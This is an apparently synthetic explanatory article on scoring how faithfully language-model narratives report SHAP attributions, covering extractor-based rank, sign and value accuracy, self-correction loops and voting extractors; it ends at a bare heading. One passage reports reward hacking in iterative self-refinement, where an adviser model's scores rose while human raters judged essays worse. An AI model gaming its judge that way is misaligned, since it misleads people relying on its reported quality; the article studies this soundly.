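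The loan narrative has both kinds of information. The text includes "48-month", which a program can match to the table. The rank of the loan length is less explicit. "Counts most against this applicant" strictly compares it only with other features that count against the applicant, and a reader infers that it ranks first overall. The wording doesn't compare previous loans with the loan length either, and the reader ranked them second because they came second in the text.

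The 2017 training method relied on numbers that appear in both the text and the table. The narrative contains neither "rank 2" nor "−0.058", so the method does not work for ranks and signs.

The two tasks also differ in what counts as true. Thomson and Reiter marked a statement as wrong only if it was false in the real world, so a true statement was accepted even if the box score didn't support it. An attribution has no such outside check, so the explanation has to be judged against the table.

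### Language models as extractors

Newer extractors can follow written instructions, so their training doesn't depend on matching numbers. This makes it feasible to ask them for an implied rank or sign, as the methods for attribution narratives do. *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (2025) reports that splitting the extraction into smaller steps let an openly licensed model match larger proprietary ones on RotoWire. Asking the model to criticize its whole table was error-prone. Checking one cell at a time improved accuracy but required many more calls to the model.

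*Map&Make* (2025) also corrected entries in the RotoWire extraction benchmark that the reports did not support. Before the correction, an extractor could lose points for leaving out something the report never mentioned.

Comparisons and derived statistics may now be easier to check too. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) describes a system that verifies generated statements by running Python scripts on the source table, with people checking a sample of the results. A script can add the scores from the first two quarters to get the half-time score, or sort four attributions by absolute size, even when no single table entry matches the sentence.

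Some researchers still rely on people, though, to count errors in current kinds of text. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) annotated 180 basketball summaries by two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and found 3,312 errors. That is about 4 per 100 words, compared with about 7 in the 2020 reports, but the newer models were given a log of every play instead of a box score. The layout of the input mattered more than the choice of model. The models made 6 to 7 errors per 100 words when the log was plain text, and about 2 when the same events were in a nested, labelled format.

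Language models can also mark errors directly, as the annotators do. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, put the cost of annotating 1,000 texts at $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $500 with paid workers. In samples from two annotation tasks, they judged 49.5% of the models' annotations fully correct, compared with 45.3% of the workers', which they reviewed only for texts written from data. Some models flagged harmlessly rounded numbers as misleading. The researchers also consider the method unsuited to omissions, since an annotator has no words to highlight when a fact is missing, whereas an extracted table shows the omission as a null.

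## Turning a narrative back into a table: the 2024 Antwerp method

In December 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues at the University of Antwerp applied the extract-and-compare approach to attribution narratives. Earlier surveys had mostly asked people which explanations they preferred, and in the closest earlier work on accuracy, researchers checked a sample by hand. In the Antwerp method, one language model writes a narrative from a SHAP table, a second model turns the narrative back into a table, and a short program compares the two tables.

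### What the generator receives

The cases come from three datasets that Martens and colleagues had used for their stories. The datasets cover loan applicants (German Credit), school students who pass or fail, and football matches in which a team does or doesn't produce the man of the match. For each dataset, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and computed SHAP attributions for 20 cases, ten from each outcome.

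The generator gets only the four features with the largest attributions, sorted by absolute size. Each row has the feature's name, its attribution, its value, the average value in the training data and a short description. The rest of the prompt explains SHAP, describes the dataset and gives the predicted probability.

Under the rules, the narrative should have about ten sentences, contain no lists or tables, and discuss only those four features. It must make each feature's rank and sign clear and briefly suggest why the feature might have had that effect. All signs refer to the same outcome, called class 1, which in the loan example is refusal.

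German Credit has 20 features, so even a flawless narrative covers only a fifth of them.

### What the extractor returns

The extractor, GPT-4o in all these experiments, gets the narrative, a description of the dataset, and a list of all the model's features with their meanings. It doesn't get the attributions, so it can't fill gaps in the narrative by copying from the table. For every feature it finds in the text, it returns four entries:

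| Entry | What the extractor returns | Loan length in the loan narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | place in the order of importance, counting from 0 | 0 |
| Sign | +1 if the feature pushed towards class 1, −1 if it pushed away | +1 |
| Feature value | a number, if the text gives an exact one; otherwise null | 48 |
| Assumption | the suggested reason, as one general sentence; otherwise null | null |

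The last entry is null because the loan narrative gives no reasons. If it had given one for the loan length, the extractor would have returned a sentence such as "Longer loans leave more time for things to go wrong", which a person could check without seeing the narrative.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes an extraction prompt based largely on the 2024 one. Under this prompt, the extractor must treat a description such as "many" or "often" as null and give the first feature in the list rank 0. The rank rule causes problems when the narrative leaves out the most important feature.

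The extractor can't return null for rank or sign. If the writer says only that the applicant's job history "played a part", the extractor still has to choose +1 or −1, and a wrong choice counts as the writer's error. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors they report come from wording so vague that no reader could work out the rank or the sign.

### The formula

The same formula gives all three scores:

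$$\text{XA} = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \text{null}} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - \text{number of nulls}}$$

*X* stands for rank, sign or value. The extracted entry for feature *j* is *x*, the entry in the original table is *x*\*, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The extracted table has *n* features. The 2024 paper calls these scores "agreement", but later papers from the same group call them rank accuracy (RA), sign accuracy (SA) and value accuracy (VA).

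For the loan narrative, with the correct entries in brackets, the calculation looks like this:

| Feature | Rank | Sign | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 0 (0) | + (+) | 48 (48) |
| Account balance | 2 (1) | − (−) | 510 (150) |
| Previous loans | 1 (2) | − (−) | 3 (3) |
| Years in job | 3 (3) | − (+) | null (2) |
| **Accuracy** | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The value score excludes the null, so leaving out the two years doesn't lower the narrative's score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues chose this rule because they didn't want to push the generator to fill its text with numbers. The rule makes sense for readability, but it lets a writer raise the score by stating fewer values. Without the false balance of 510, the loan narrative would have a value accuracy of 1. For a narrative with no numbers, value accuracy is undefined (0/0). Ichmoukhamedov and Martens later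 changed the rule and counted nulls as correct.

### What an omission costs

Suppose the whole narrative were this sentence:

> The 48-month loan length counted most against this applicant.

The extracted table has one row, and its rank, sign and value are all correct. The narrative scores 1 on all three measures, although it leaves out both features that counted in the applicant's favour.

A narrative that omits the top feature can score 0 on rank accuracy even if it has the other features in the right order. Suppose it discusses account balance, previous loans and years in job, in that order, but never mentions loan length, the top feature. The extractor has to give the first feature mentioned rank 0, so it returns ranks 0, 1 and 2. The correct ranks are 1, 2 and 3, so rank accuracy is 0. Kendall's tau for those three features would be 1.

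The cost of an omission therefore depends on where the missing feature stood:

| Feature left out | Ranks extracted for the other three | Correct ranks | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Account balance | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 0.33 |
| Previous loans | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.67 |
| Years in job | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

Leaving out the main reason for a refusal is worse than leaving out a trivial one, so one could defend this pattern. But a writer can get a rank accuracy of 0 either by omitting one feature or by putting all four in the wrong order, and the two problems need different corrections.

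The scores can also miss invented features, because the formula ignores any extracted feature that the model doesn't use. A narrative could end with a sentence attributing the outcome to the applicant's criminal record, which appears nowhere in the data, and keep all its scores.

The prompt asks for exactly four named features, so omissions should be uncommon in these experiments. But anyone who applies the formula to text from another source also needs to measure coverage, meaning how fully the narrative includes the features that the table marks as important. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* reports a coverage measure alongside the three accuracy scores.

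### Testing the extractor

All of this depends on whether the extractor reads the narratives correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it as an alarm that goes off if any rank or sign in the extracted table differs from the original. Such an alarm can fail in two ways. A miss is a faulty narrative that passes, and a false alarm is a correct narrative that the method flags. (The paper treats "faithful" as the positive result, so its "false negative" is a false alarm and its "false positive" is a miss.)

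To test whether the method missed errors, the Antwerp team needed narratives that were certain to contain them. They shuffled the attributions among the four features before giving the table to GPT-4o, then compared the resulting narratives with the unshuffled tables. The method flagged all 60 narratives.

To look for false alarms, they used 60 narratives that their own team members had written from the same kind of prompt. The method flagged eight. On inspection, seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to yield a rank or sign, and one was correct. They assumed the other 52 were correct, which gives one false alarm in 53 correct narratives.

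| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty narratives (from shuffled tables) | 60 | 0 |
| Correct narratives (human-written) | 1 | 52 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. If the true miss rate were 5%, the method would still catch all 60 about one time in twenty, so a rate of that size remains possible. By the same standard, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 9%.

The first test was also easy. A shuffle that changes the order of four features moves about three of them on average, and one mismatch among the eight ranks and signs is enough to trigger the alarm. The extractor could misread several entries and still flag the narrative. A single reversed sign, like the one for years in job in the loan narrative, is much harder to catch, because the extractor has to read that particular entry correctly. The second test doesn't show whether it can, because the assumption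 that the 52 unflagged narratives were correct is based on the first test. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* cites the 2024 work as having found that misses never occur, but a test on 60 badly scrambled narratives can't establish that.

A more direct check is to compare each extracted table with its narrative by hand. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* did this for 100 narratives, using a newer extractor from a different company, and 94 of the extracted tables were correct in every entry.

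Vague wording seems to be the main difficulty. In one football narrative from He and Martens, good ball possession "slightly" improved a team's odds and its shots on goal gave a "minor" boost. The features appeared in the right order, but the extractor still got their ranks wrong. It got them right in another version, which described possession as the "second most impactful" factor. Accuracy also varied by extractor, with five language models averaging rank accuracies from 0.86 to 0.91 on the same 100 narratives.

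### Scores for 2024 models and for people

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then compared four language models as generators. All four have long since been superseded, so the figures describe the state of the technology in 2024. Each model wrote 60 narratives in each of four identical runs, and the table gives the lowest and highest averages:

| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B | Human writers |
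|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.904–0.975 | 0.879–0.908 | 0.838–0.867 | 0.820–0.829 | 0.936–0.966 |
| Sign | 0.983–0.987 | 0.983–0.988 | 0.983–0.996 | 0.962 | 0.971–0.975 |
| Value | 0.962–0.987 | 0.982–0.984 | 0.981–0.989 | 0.994–1.000 | 0.933–0.954 |

The models made few sign errors. Each run had 240 signs (60 narratives with four features each), so these scores correspond to between one and nine wrong signs per run.

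Rank was harder, although the generator only had to follow the order of the list. Rank scores were lower partly because one swap loses two points. If every rank error were a single swapped pair, Llama 3's score would mean a swap in about a third of its narratives. Vague wording that misled the extractor would also lower the score.

The human writers were better than most of the models at rank, but worse than three of the four at sign and worse than all of them at value. The team had asked them to avoid exact decimals, but the formula counts only exact matches as correct, so some of the writers' value errors may be harmless rounding.

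The human scores also give some idea of how stable the extractor is. The human texts were the same in all four runs, yet their rank accuracy varied by 0.03. The extractor must have caused that variation, even though its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. A difference of that size between two generators is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

GPT-4o was also both writer and extractor, which may have given it an advantage. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used an outside extractor because language models tend to favour text from their own family. It is unclear whether that tendency affects a task as narrow as reading off ranks, and the human writers' high rank scores suggest that GPT-4o could read other people's prose well enough.

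Averages over three datasets can also hide large differences between them. Mistral Large's rank accuracy was 0.922 on German Credit and 0.772 on the student data. The football results can't be compared, because the football and student tables in the 16 December 2024 version of the paper contain identical numbers. Both tables have "Student" in the heading, so the football figures are probably missing.

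### The long and the short prompt

The instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried a short prompt, which contained the same data but only a brief description of the task. Across the four models, the scores were:

| Prompt | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.82–0.93 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Short | 0.64–0.80 | 0.77–0.92 | 0.94–0.97 |

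Value accuracy hardly changed, presumably because copying a number takes no special instruction. Rank accuracy may have dropped even if the short prompt didn't lead to more false statements. The long prompt tells the generator to make the ranks clear. Without that instruction, the generator might discuss the features in whatever order reads best, and the extractor would have to infer a ranking that the text wasn't meant to convey.

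### Tables that contradict common sense

The most interesting experiment began as a check that the scores would fall when they should. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the four features in each table and flipped all their signs, but otherwise used the same prompt. The loan table would become:

| Feature | Feature value | Original attribution | Manipulated attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
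| Years in job | 2 | +0.010 | −0.135 |
| Previous loans | 3 | −0.058 | +0.060 |
| Account balance | 150 | −0.060 | +0.058 |
| Loan length | 48 months | +0.135 | −0.010 |

A generator that followed this table would write that two years in a job strongly favoured approval and that a 48-month loan helped a little. Against the original table, the narrative's rank accuracy would be 0, because reversing the order of four features leaves none in its original position. Its sign accuracy would also be 0, but its value accuracy would be 1, because the feature values haven't changed.

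In practice generators make some mistakes, and a mistaken sign in a flipped table matches the original. The models had misreported at most about 4% of signs in ordinary tables, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues expected a sign accuracy of about 0.04. The actual scores were much higher:

| Generator | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.012–0.037 | 0.288–0.312 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.008–0.025 | 0.237–0.267 |
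| Mistral Large | 0.017–0.037 | 0.150–0.175 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.054–0.062 | 0.308–0.312 |

The results for rank and value were as expected. But the narratives contradicted between 15% and 31% of the signs in the tables the generators had received, and in each case gave the true sign instead.

The generators had no access to the original tables. The flipped tables were absurd, with goals lowering a football team's chances of an award, so the models probably wrote what made sense instead. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues connect this to language models' known tendency to rely on what they learned in training when a prompt conflicts with it. They also suspect that asking for a reason makes it worse. It is harder to explain why scoring five goals would hurt a team than why it would help. Running the flipped tables without asking for reasons would at least partly test this idea.

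They looked more closely at the student data, pooling 320 narratives from all four models. The sign of past class failures changed back most often. This fits the explanation, because it is hard to think why failing more classes would help a student pass. The changes also went in the intuitive direction, so that going out a lot became bad for a student's grades again. This is weaker evidence, because whether a feature helps or hurts depends largely on whether its value is above or below average, so once a sign changes, its new direction is mostly determined.

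The extractor could have introduced some of the restored signs, since it is also a language model and might return −1 for "her three failed classes helped her". But the same extractor processed all the narratives and found almost twice as many restored signs in GPT-4o's as in Mistral Large's, so the generators must account for much of the effect. He and Martens also found a case by reading the text. A student's table counted the absence of family support in the student's favour, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage.

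Nobody had manipulated that table. Real SHAP tables contain counterintuitive signs, such as the one for years in job in the loan example, and the flipped-table results suggest that a generator is most likely to get these signs wrong. Sign accuracy on ordinary cases may be as high as 0.98 mostly because few of their signs are surprising. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* finds the same kind of sign error in some newer models.

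Such errors defeat the purpose of the explanation, because people most need to know about a model when it has learned something strange about family support or job tenure.

### Similarity to human text

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried two measures that don't use the extracted ranks and signs. The first compares the narrative with one that a person wrote from the same table. An embedding model converts each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how similar the texts are, with 1 meaning that the vectors point the same way. For comparison, they also used BLEURT, a model trained to score how close a text is in meaning to a reference.

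For 42 of the 60 human narratives, the GPT-4o narrative with the highest cosine similarity was the one based on the same table. The same was true of the highest BLEURT score for 29 narratives. Picking at random would give at most three correct matches on average.

They were much less sensitive to errors. When the generators worked from the flipped tables, the scores changed as follows:

| Generator | Change in cosine similarity | Change in BLEURT |
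|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.011 to −0.002 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.006 to −0.003 | −0.023 to −0.019 |
| Mistral Large | −0.008 to −0.005 | −0.025 to −0.018 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.006 to −0.005 | −0.010 to −0.009 |

Every change is negative, so on average both measures can detect that something is wrong with a batch of 60 narratives. But the cosine similarity was about 0.92 to 0.93 for truthful narratives and still above 0.91 when the order was reversed and most of the signs were wrong. It varied by almost as much between models working from correct tables. A flipped narrative mentions the same features, values and football match, which make up most of what the embedding captures. BLEU had a similar weakness with the basketball reports.

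The similarity scores also require a human-written narrative for every case, which a bank with thousands of applicants won't have. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest training a specialized measure on top of the embeddings, which might capture rank and sign better.

### Perplexity and the suggested reasons

The other measure is for the assumptions, which the SHAP table can't settle. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For a sentence of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it:

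$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

If a sentence has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. A higher perplexity means a more surprising sentence. The researchers hoped that an unreasonable assumption would be surprising, and for simple sentences this works. With a small Llama 3 model, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

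The perplexity check also worked on real assumptions from the narratives. The team rewrote 47 of them by hand to be less reasonable, and perplexity rose for 42. It fell most for one about whether an active social life helps or harms a student's grades, which people could reasonably argue either way.

The flipped tables should then have raised perplexity, since the generators had to justify attributions that made no sense. Instead, perplexity fell in every comparison for Llama 3 (by 12 to 18 points) and Mistral Large (by 4 to 16 points), from averages of roughly 75 to 95. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose in some runs and fell in others.

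The rewritten assumptions were blunt reversals, whereas a language model justifying a strange claim words it as naturally as possible. Given a table in which many shots on goal count against a team, it might write that frequent shooting can be a sign of poor finishing, an ordinary remark about football. Where the generator restored the intuitive sign, the accompanying reason is ordinary too. Perplexity also responds to spelling and unusual phrasing, which have nothing to do with whether a reason is sound. He and Martens tried perplexity again in a pilot experiment, found only negligible differences that they couldn't interpret, and left it out of their evaluation.

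## Using the scores to make a language model correct its own text

A program that identifies which rank or sign in a narrative is wrong can also prompt the language model to fix it. In March 2026, He and Martens published a system that does this. A language model writes a narrative, the extractor and a comparison program check it against the attribution table, and the model revises the text in response.

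### The correction loop

The generator and extractor work much as they did in the 2024 method, with nearly the same prompts. After each draft, the program reports which entries are wrong. For the loan narrative, it would report errors in the rank and value of account balance, the rank of previous loans and the sign of years in job. It doesn't give the right answers, but the generator can look them up in the table, which is still in its prompt.

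He and Martens also tried two optional roles, a critic and a coherence agent. The critic uses a fixed program to turn the same errors into instructions: discuss the account balance before the previous loans, change 510 to 150, and present the job as counting against the applicant. In one version, a language model then condenses these instructions. The coherence agent looks for awkward transitions and poor structure and proposes edits. It receives only the narrative, not the attribution table.

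The tests covered 100 cases, 20 from each of five datasets: the three from the 2024 work plus one on diabetes and one on strokes. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote the first drafts in four runs, and He and Martens kept the worst run so that there would be more to correct. Five other models then took over: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which now have successors. Each model filled every role in its own system.

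The main experiments allowed up to two revisions of each narrative. Revision stopped as soon as the extractor found no errors, except in setups with a coherence agent, where every narrative went through both revisions.

### When a missing number counts as correct

He and Martens also changed the formula for the three scores:

$$\text{XA} = \frac{\text{entries that match the table} + \text{nulls}}{n \times M}$$

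*M* is the number of narratives and *n* is the number of features in each, which is four here. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues left nulls out of the calculation, but here a null counts as correct. The loan narrative gives three feature values, two of them correct, and no figure for years in job, which is therefore a null. Counting that null as correct raises the narrative's value accuracy from 2/3 to 3/4 without changing the text.

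Their reason is that the extractor should return null when a narrative says only "many". That is true, but it shows only that the extractor is correct, and value accuracy is supposed to score the narrative.

There is a third convention. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, describe a system that writes medical explanations for different readers. Its texts for patients leave out the feature values on purpose, and their value score is 0.000, so a missing value apparently counts as a wrong one. The three rules give very different results for variants of the loan narrative:

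| Feature values in the narrative | Nulls left out | Nulls correct | Nulls wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 3 and the false 510 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 48 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| only the false 510 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| none | undefined | 1 | 0 |

Under the new rule, a narrative whose only figure is false still scores 0.75. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026) went back to leaving nulls out, so its value accuracy isn't comparable with He and Martens's metric of the same name.

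### Average accuracy and the share of faulty narratives

The first drafts had an average rank accuracy of 0.900, a sign accuracy of 0.958 and a value accuracy of 0.990, but 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error.

The averages are per entry, and each narrative has twelve entries: four ranks, four signs and four values. Across 100 narratives, the scores correspond to 40 wrong ranks, 17 wrong signs and 4 wrong values, or 61 errors in 1,200 entries (about 5%). A single wrong entry makes a narrative faulty, so errors spread at random would have made about 47 narratives faulty. The actual number is lower because errors tend to occur together in the same narratives. A wrong rank, in particular, nearly always comes with a second one.

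Average accuracy doesn't determine the share of faulty narratives, because the extent to which errors cluster in the same narratives varies. Two of the DeepSeek systems finished with the same overall accuracy, 0.942, but one left 24 faulty narratives and the other 32. An applicant who has been refused a loan gets only one narrative, so the share of faulty narratives is the more useful figure for that person.

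### Results for the five designs

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the results were:

| Design | Feedback to the generator | Faulty narratives in the first draft, after one revision, after two | Final rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | which entries are wrong | 30, 6, 3 | 0.990 |
| Critic | instructions, condensed by a language model | 30, 13, 9 | 0.960 |
| Critic-Rule | instructions from a fixed program | 30, 10, 8 | 0.960 |
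| Coherent | as Critic, plus coherence edits | 30, 20, 28 | 0.860 |
| Coherent-Rule | as Critic-Rule, plus coherence edits | 30, 22, 25 | 0.878 |

The first drafts are the same ones as before. The extractor simply found 30 faulty narratives on this reading instead of 31.

The Basic Design did best, although it gives the least guidance. Its three remaining faulty narratives contained four wrong ranks and one wrong value.

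The coherence agent undid much of the progress. Some of its suggestions were sensible, such as deleting "slightly" from a narrative that said the most influential factor "slightly boosted" a student's chances. But it also tended to suggest grouping the factors that helped separately from those that hurt, which changes the order in which the features appear. In one credit narrative, it recommended moving a sentence about other instalment plans to the end of the favourable factors. The generator received both kinds of feedback together, and no later step corrected the errors introduced by the last set of coherence edits. He and Martens did not try the obvious remedy of editing for coherence first and correcting the facts afterwards.

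Part of the loss in rank accuracy may also come from how rank is measured. An extractor that relies on order of mention will record wrong ranks for a narrative that presents all the favourable factors first, even if the narrative makes no false claim about importance. Sign accuracy improved slightly for both coherence designs, from about 0.96 to 0.98.

The other models needed more help than Claude. These are the faulty narratives left after two revisions:

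| Model | Basic | Critic | Critic-Rule | Coherent | Coherent-Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

DeepSeek left 14 errors in the Basic Design, ten of which He and Martens attribute to feedback that identified the error without giving the correction. Claude and GPT-5 seem to have found the correct entries in the table themselves.

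None of the designs includes a revision without feedback, so the experiments don't show how many errors a second attempt alone would have fixed. But Claude's gains don't come only from its being newer than the model that wrote the drafts. Claude's own first drafts had a rank accuracy of 0.895, no better than the older model's, and this rose to 0.970 in the Critic-Rule Design.

### Eight features and ten rounds

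He and Martens ran two more tests with the Critic-Rule Design, one with twice as many features in each narrative and one with the loop extended to ten rounds, counting the first draft.

| Model | Final rank accuracy, four features | Rank accuracy with eight features, first draft and final | Faulty narratives after ten rounds | Of these, extraction mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.960 | 0.750, 0.939 | 8 | 6 |
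| GPT-5 | 0.968 | 0.740, 0.829 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.978 | 0.783, 0.968 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.980 | 0.729, 0.808 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 0.656, 0.804 | 5 | 5 |

Eight features are harder to rank than four, and a single mistake can lower the score more, since one misplaced feature can push seven others out of position. All five models started from the same 100 drafts, so their first-draft scores, from 0.656 to 0.783, differ only because the models read those drafts differently. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about 100 of the 800 ranks.

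Most models stopped improving after the second revision, though Llama took about six. At the end, 27 narratives across the five systems still counted as faulty, but He and Martens judged 23 of them arguably correct. The extractor had misread those texts, so the loop kept requesting corrections to them for nine rounds.

### Where the remaining errors come from

He and Martens read the narratives that remained faulty and sorted them by cause. In the first drafts, the main causes were ordinary slips and attributions that contradict common sense, such as counting a lack of family support in a student's favour. With Claude as the generator, the loop corrected both kinds of error. This is probably its most valuable result, because the flipped tables of 2024 had shown that a generator readily replaces a surprising sign with a plausible one. Claude could evidently keep the surprising sign once the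 feedback pointed to it.

Rank errors were harder to correct. One narrative about a student discussed four features in the correct order but introduced the last and least important one, past class failures, with the words "most critically". The extractor ranked failures second and moved the feature that was actually second, going out, down to fourth. The critic therefore told the generator to reorder the sentences, which were already in the right order, and to change nothing else. The generator left the text unchanged, so the misleading phrase remained.

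He and Martens consider the extractor's reading correct here, but the phrase allows at least three:

| Reading of "most critically" | Ranks of the four features, in order of mention | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mere emphasis | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| failures is second (the extractor's reading) | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 |
| failures is the most important feature | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 0 |

The narrative is badly written, so its score should fall, but the size of the drop depends on a guess about what the phrase means.

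Other narratives contain no contradiction but give too little information to rank the features. In the football narrative, for example, possession "slightly" improved a team's odds and its shots gave a "minor" boost. The order of mention suggests that possession mattered more, but the wording doesn't settle it. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, or "somewhat" more, and so on, and recorded the share of time the model chose. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced 50% in all 30 runs, while "moderately" typically produced 45%. This is the reverse of the extractor's task, and Tabach tested only one small model and no people. Still, if a model acts on "slightly" and "mildly" the same way, an extractor has little reason to rank one above the other.

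### Five extractors voting

To reduce extraction mistakes, He and Martens replaced the single extractor with all five models and took the majority answer for each entry. Adding up the five designs gives 500 final narratives per generator:

| Generator | Faulty narratives, one extractor | Faulty narratives, five voting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 74 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 71 | 86 |
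| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 122 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 111 | 83 |

Claude's Basic Design went from three faulty narratives to one, which still had a wrong savings figure. DeepSeek's systems got worse, apparently because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the other extractors outvoted it.

Voting works well when voters are usually right and make independent mistakes. Five such extractors that each read an entry correctly 90% of the time would have a correct majority 99% of the time. On a vague sentence, where each is right perhaps 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time. The 18 extraction mistakes that remained after voting in Claude's systems are consistent with this, as ten had two correct votes out of five, four had one and four had none. DeepSeek was right in 13 of the 18.

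A close vote might be more useful as a warning than as a way to settle the rank. If capable extractors split three to two over which feature came second, the sentence probably needs rewriting, whichever side is correct. The system does not use the votes this way, and doing so would miss the four cases in which all the extractors gave the same wrong answer.

### The same extractor gives the feedback and the score

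The main experiments use the same extractor to send narratives back for revision and to judge whether the revisions worked, which inflates the results.

When the extractor misreads a correct narrative, the generator rewrites it until the extractor reads it correctly. The score goes up, although the original contained no error. Some of the drop from 30 narratives counted as faulty to 3 comes from rewrites like this, including that of the football narrative.

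The opposite mistake, overlooking an error, is more serious because the narrative then leaves the loop and nobody looks at it again. Suppose the extractor passes 10% of the faulty narratives each time it reads them. Of 30 sent back for revision, about six would pass within the next two readings and about 18 within the next nine, even if the generator never fixed anything. He and Martens left overlooked errors out of their study, partly because the 2024 validation had found none, but that test used a different extractor and only badly scrambled narratives. At a 10% miss rate, most of Claude's 27 corrections would still be genuine. An outside extractor could check this by reading the final texts, including those that passed. The voting experiment doesn't provide that check because the voters also supplied the feedback.

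In other tasks, similar loops have raised scores more than they improved the text. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays on the advice of another copy of GPT-3.5. The adviser's scores rose far above those of human raters, who thought the last drafts had got worse. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The size of the improvement can also depend on the judge. In *STRIVE* (2026), a study of a different writing task, two judges agreed that revision helped overall. But for the two closed-source generators, where the judges' scores are directly comparable, a GPT judge fully accepted 28.3% of outputs without revision and 74.8% with it, while a Qwen judge fully accepted 51.7% without revision and 48.7% with it.

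The attribution loop has less room for this because it checks facts, such as whether an account balance is 150, while essay quality is a matter of opinion. Pan and colleagues also found that a copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier drafts gave scores close to the human ones, and He and Martens's extractor also reads each draft on its own. Rank is the most vulnerable of the three scores because reading it takes the most interpretation. A simple precaution is to use another company's model for one of the roles. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) found this effective against circular scoring when combined with checks against source documents.

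### Extractors outside the loop

Musicco and colleagues come closer to an independent check. They compute the same three scores, but only after the texts are finished. During writing, a reviewing model from a different family checks each draft against a rubric and sends it back if necessary. Two extractors not used in the writing are then applied to the finished text. One is a program that searches for feature names, numbers and phrases such as "raises" or "positive contribution", and the other is GPT-5.4-mini.

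The two often disagree about sign accuracy, even though they read the same explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions:

| Texts | Program | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, one prompt, no particular reader | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.6, one prompt, for patients | 0.337 | 0.992 |
| Explingo, an earlier system rebuilt for comparison | 0.075 | 0.999 |
| Full system, for patients | 0.376 | 0.698 |

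Explingo is scored as getting nearly every sign wrong when the program is the extractor, but nearly every sign right with a different extractor. The program evidently can't parse Explingo's free wording. A correction loop that relied on the program would push the generator towards the phrases on the program's list.

The first row raises another question because, with GPT-5.4-mini as the extractor, the single-prompt texts from Qwen3.6 also score 1.000 on value and rank, which leaves a correction loop nothing to correct. Better input may partly explain these scores, since the prompt for these texts states the direction of each contribution.

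The full system's patient texts score lowest on sign, even though its reviewer's rubric includes direction. Their rank accuracy is only 0.789, partly by design. The system moves features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places and the others down by 0.31. Musicco and colleagues consider this a reasonable adaptation to the reader. He and Martens's loop would count this reordering as an error and try to reverse it.

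### Clearer to the extractor or clearer to the reader

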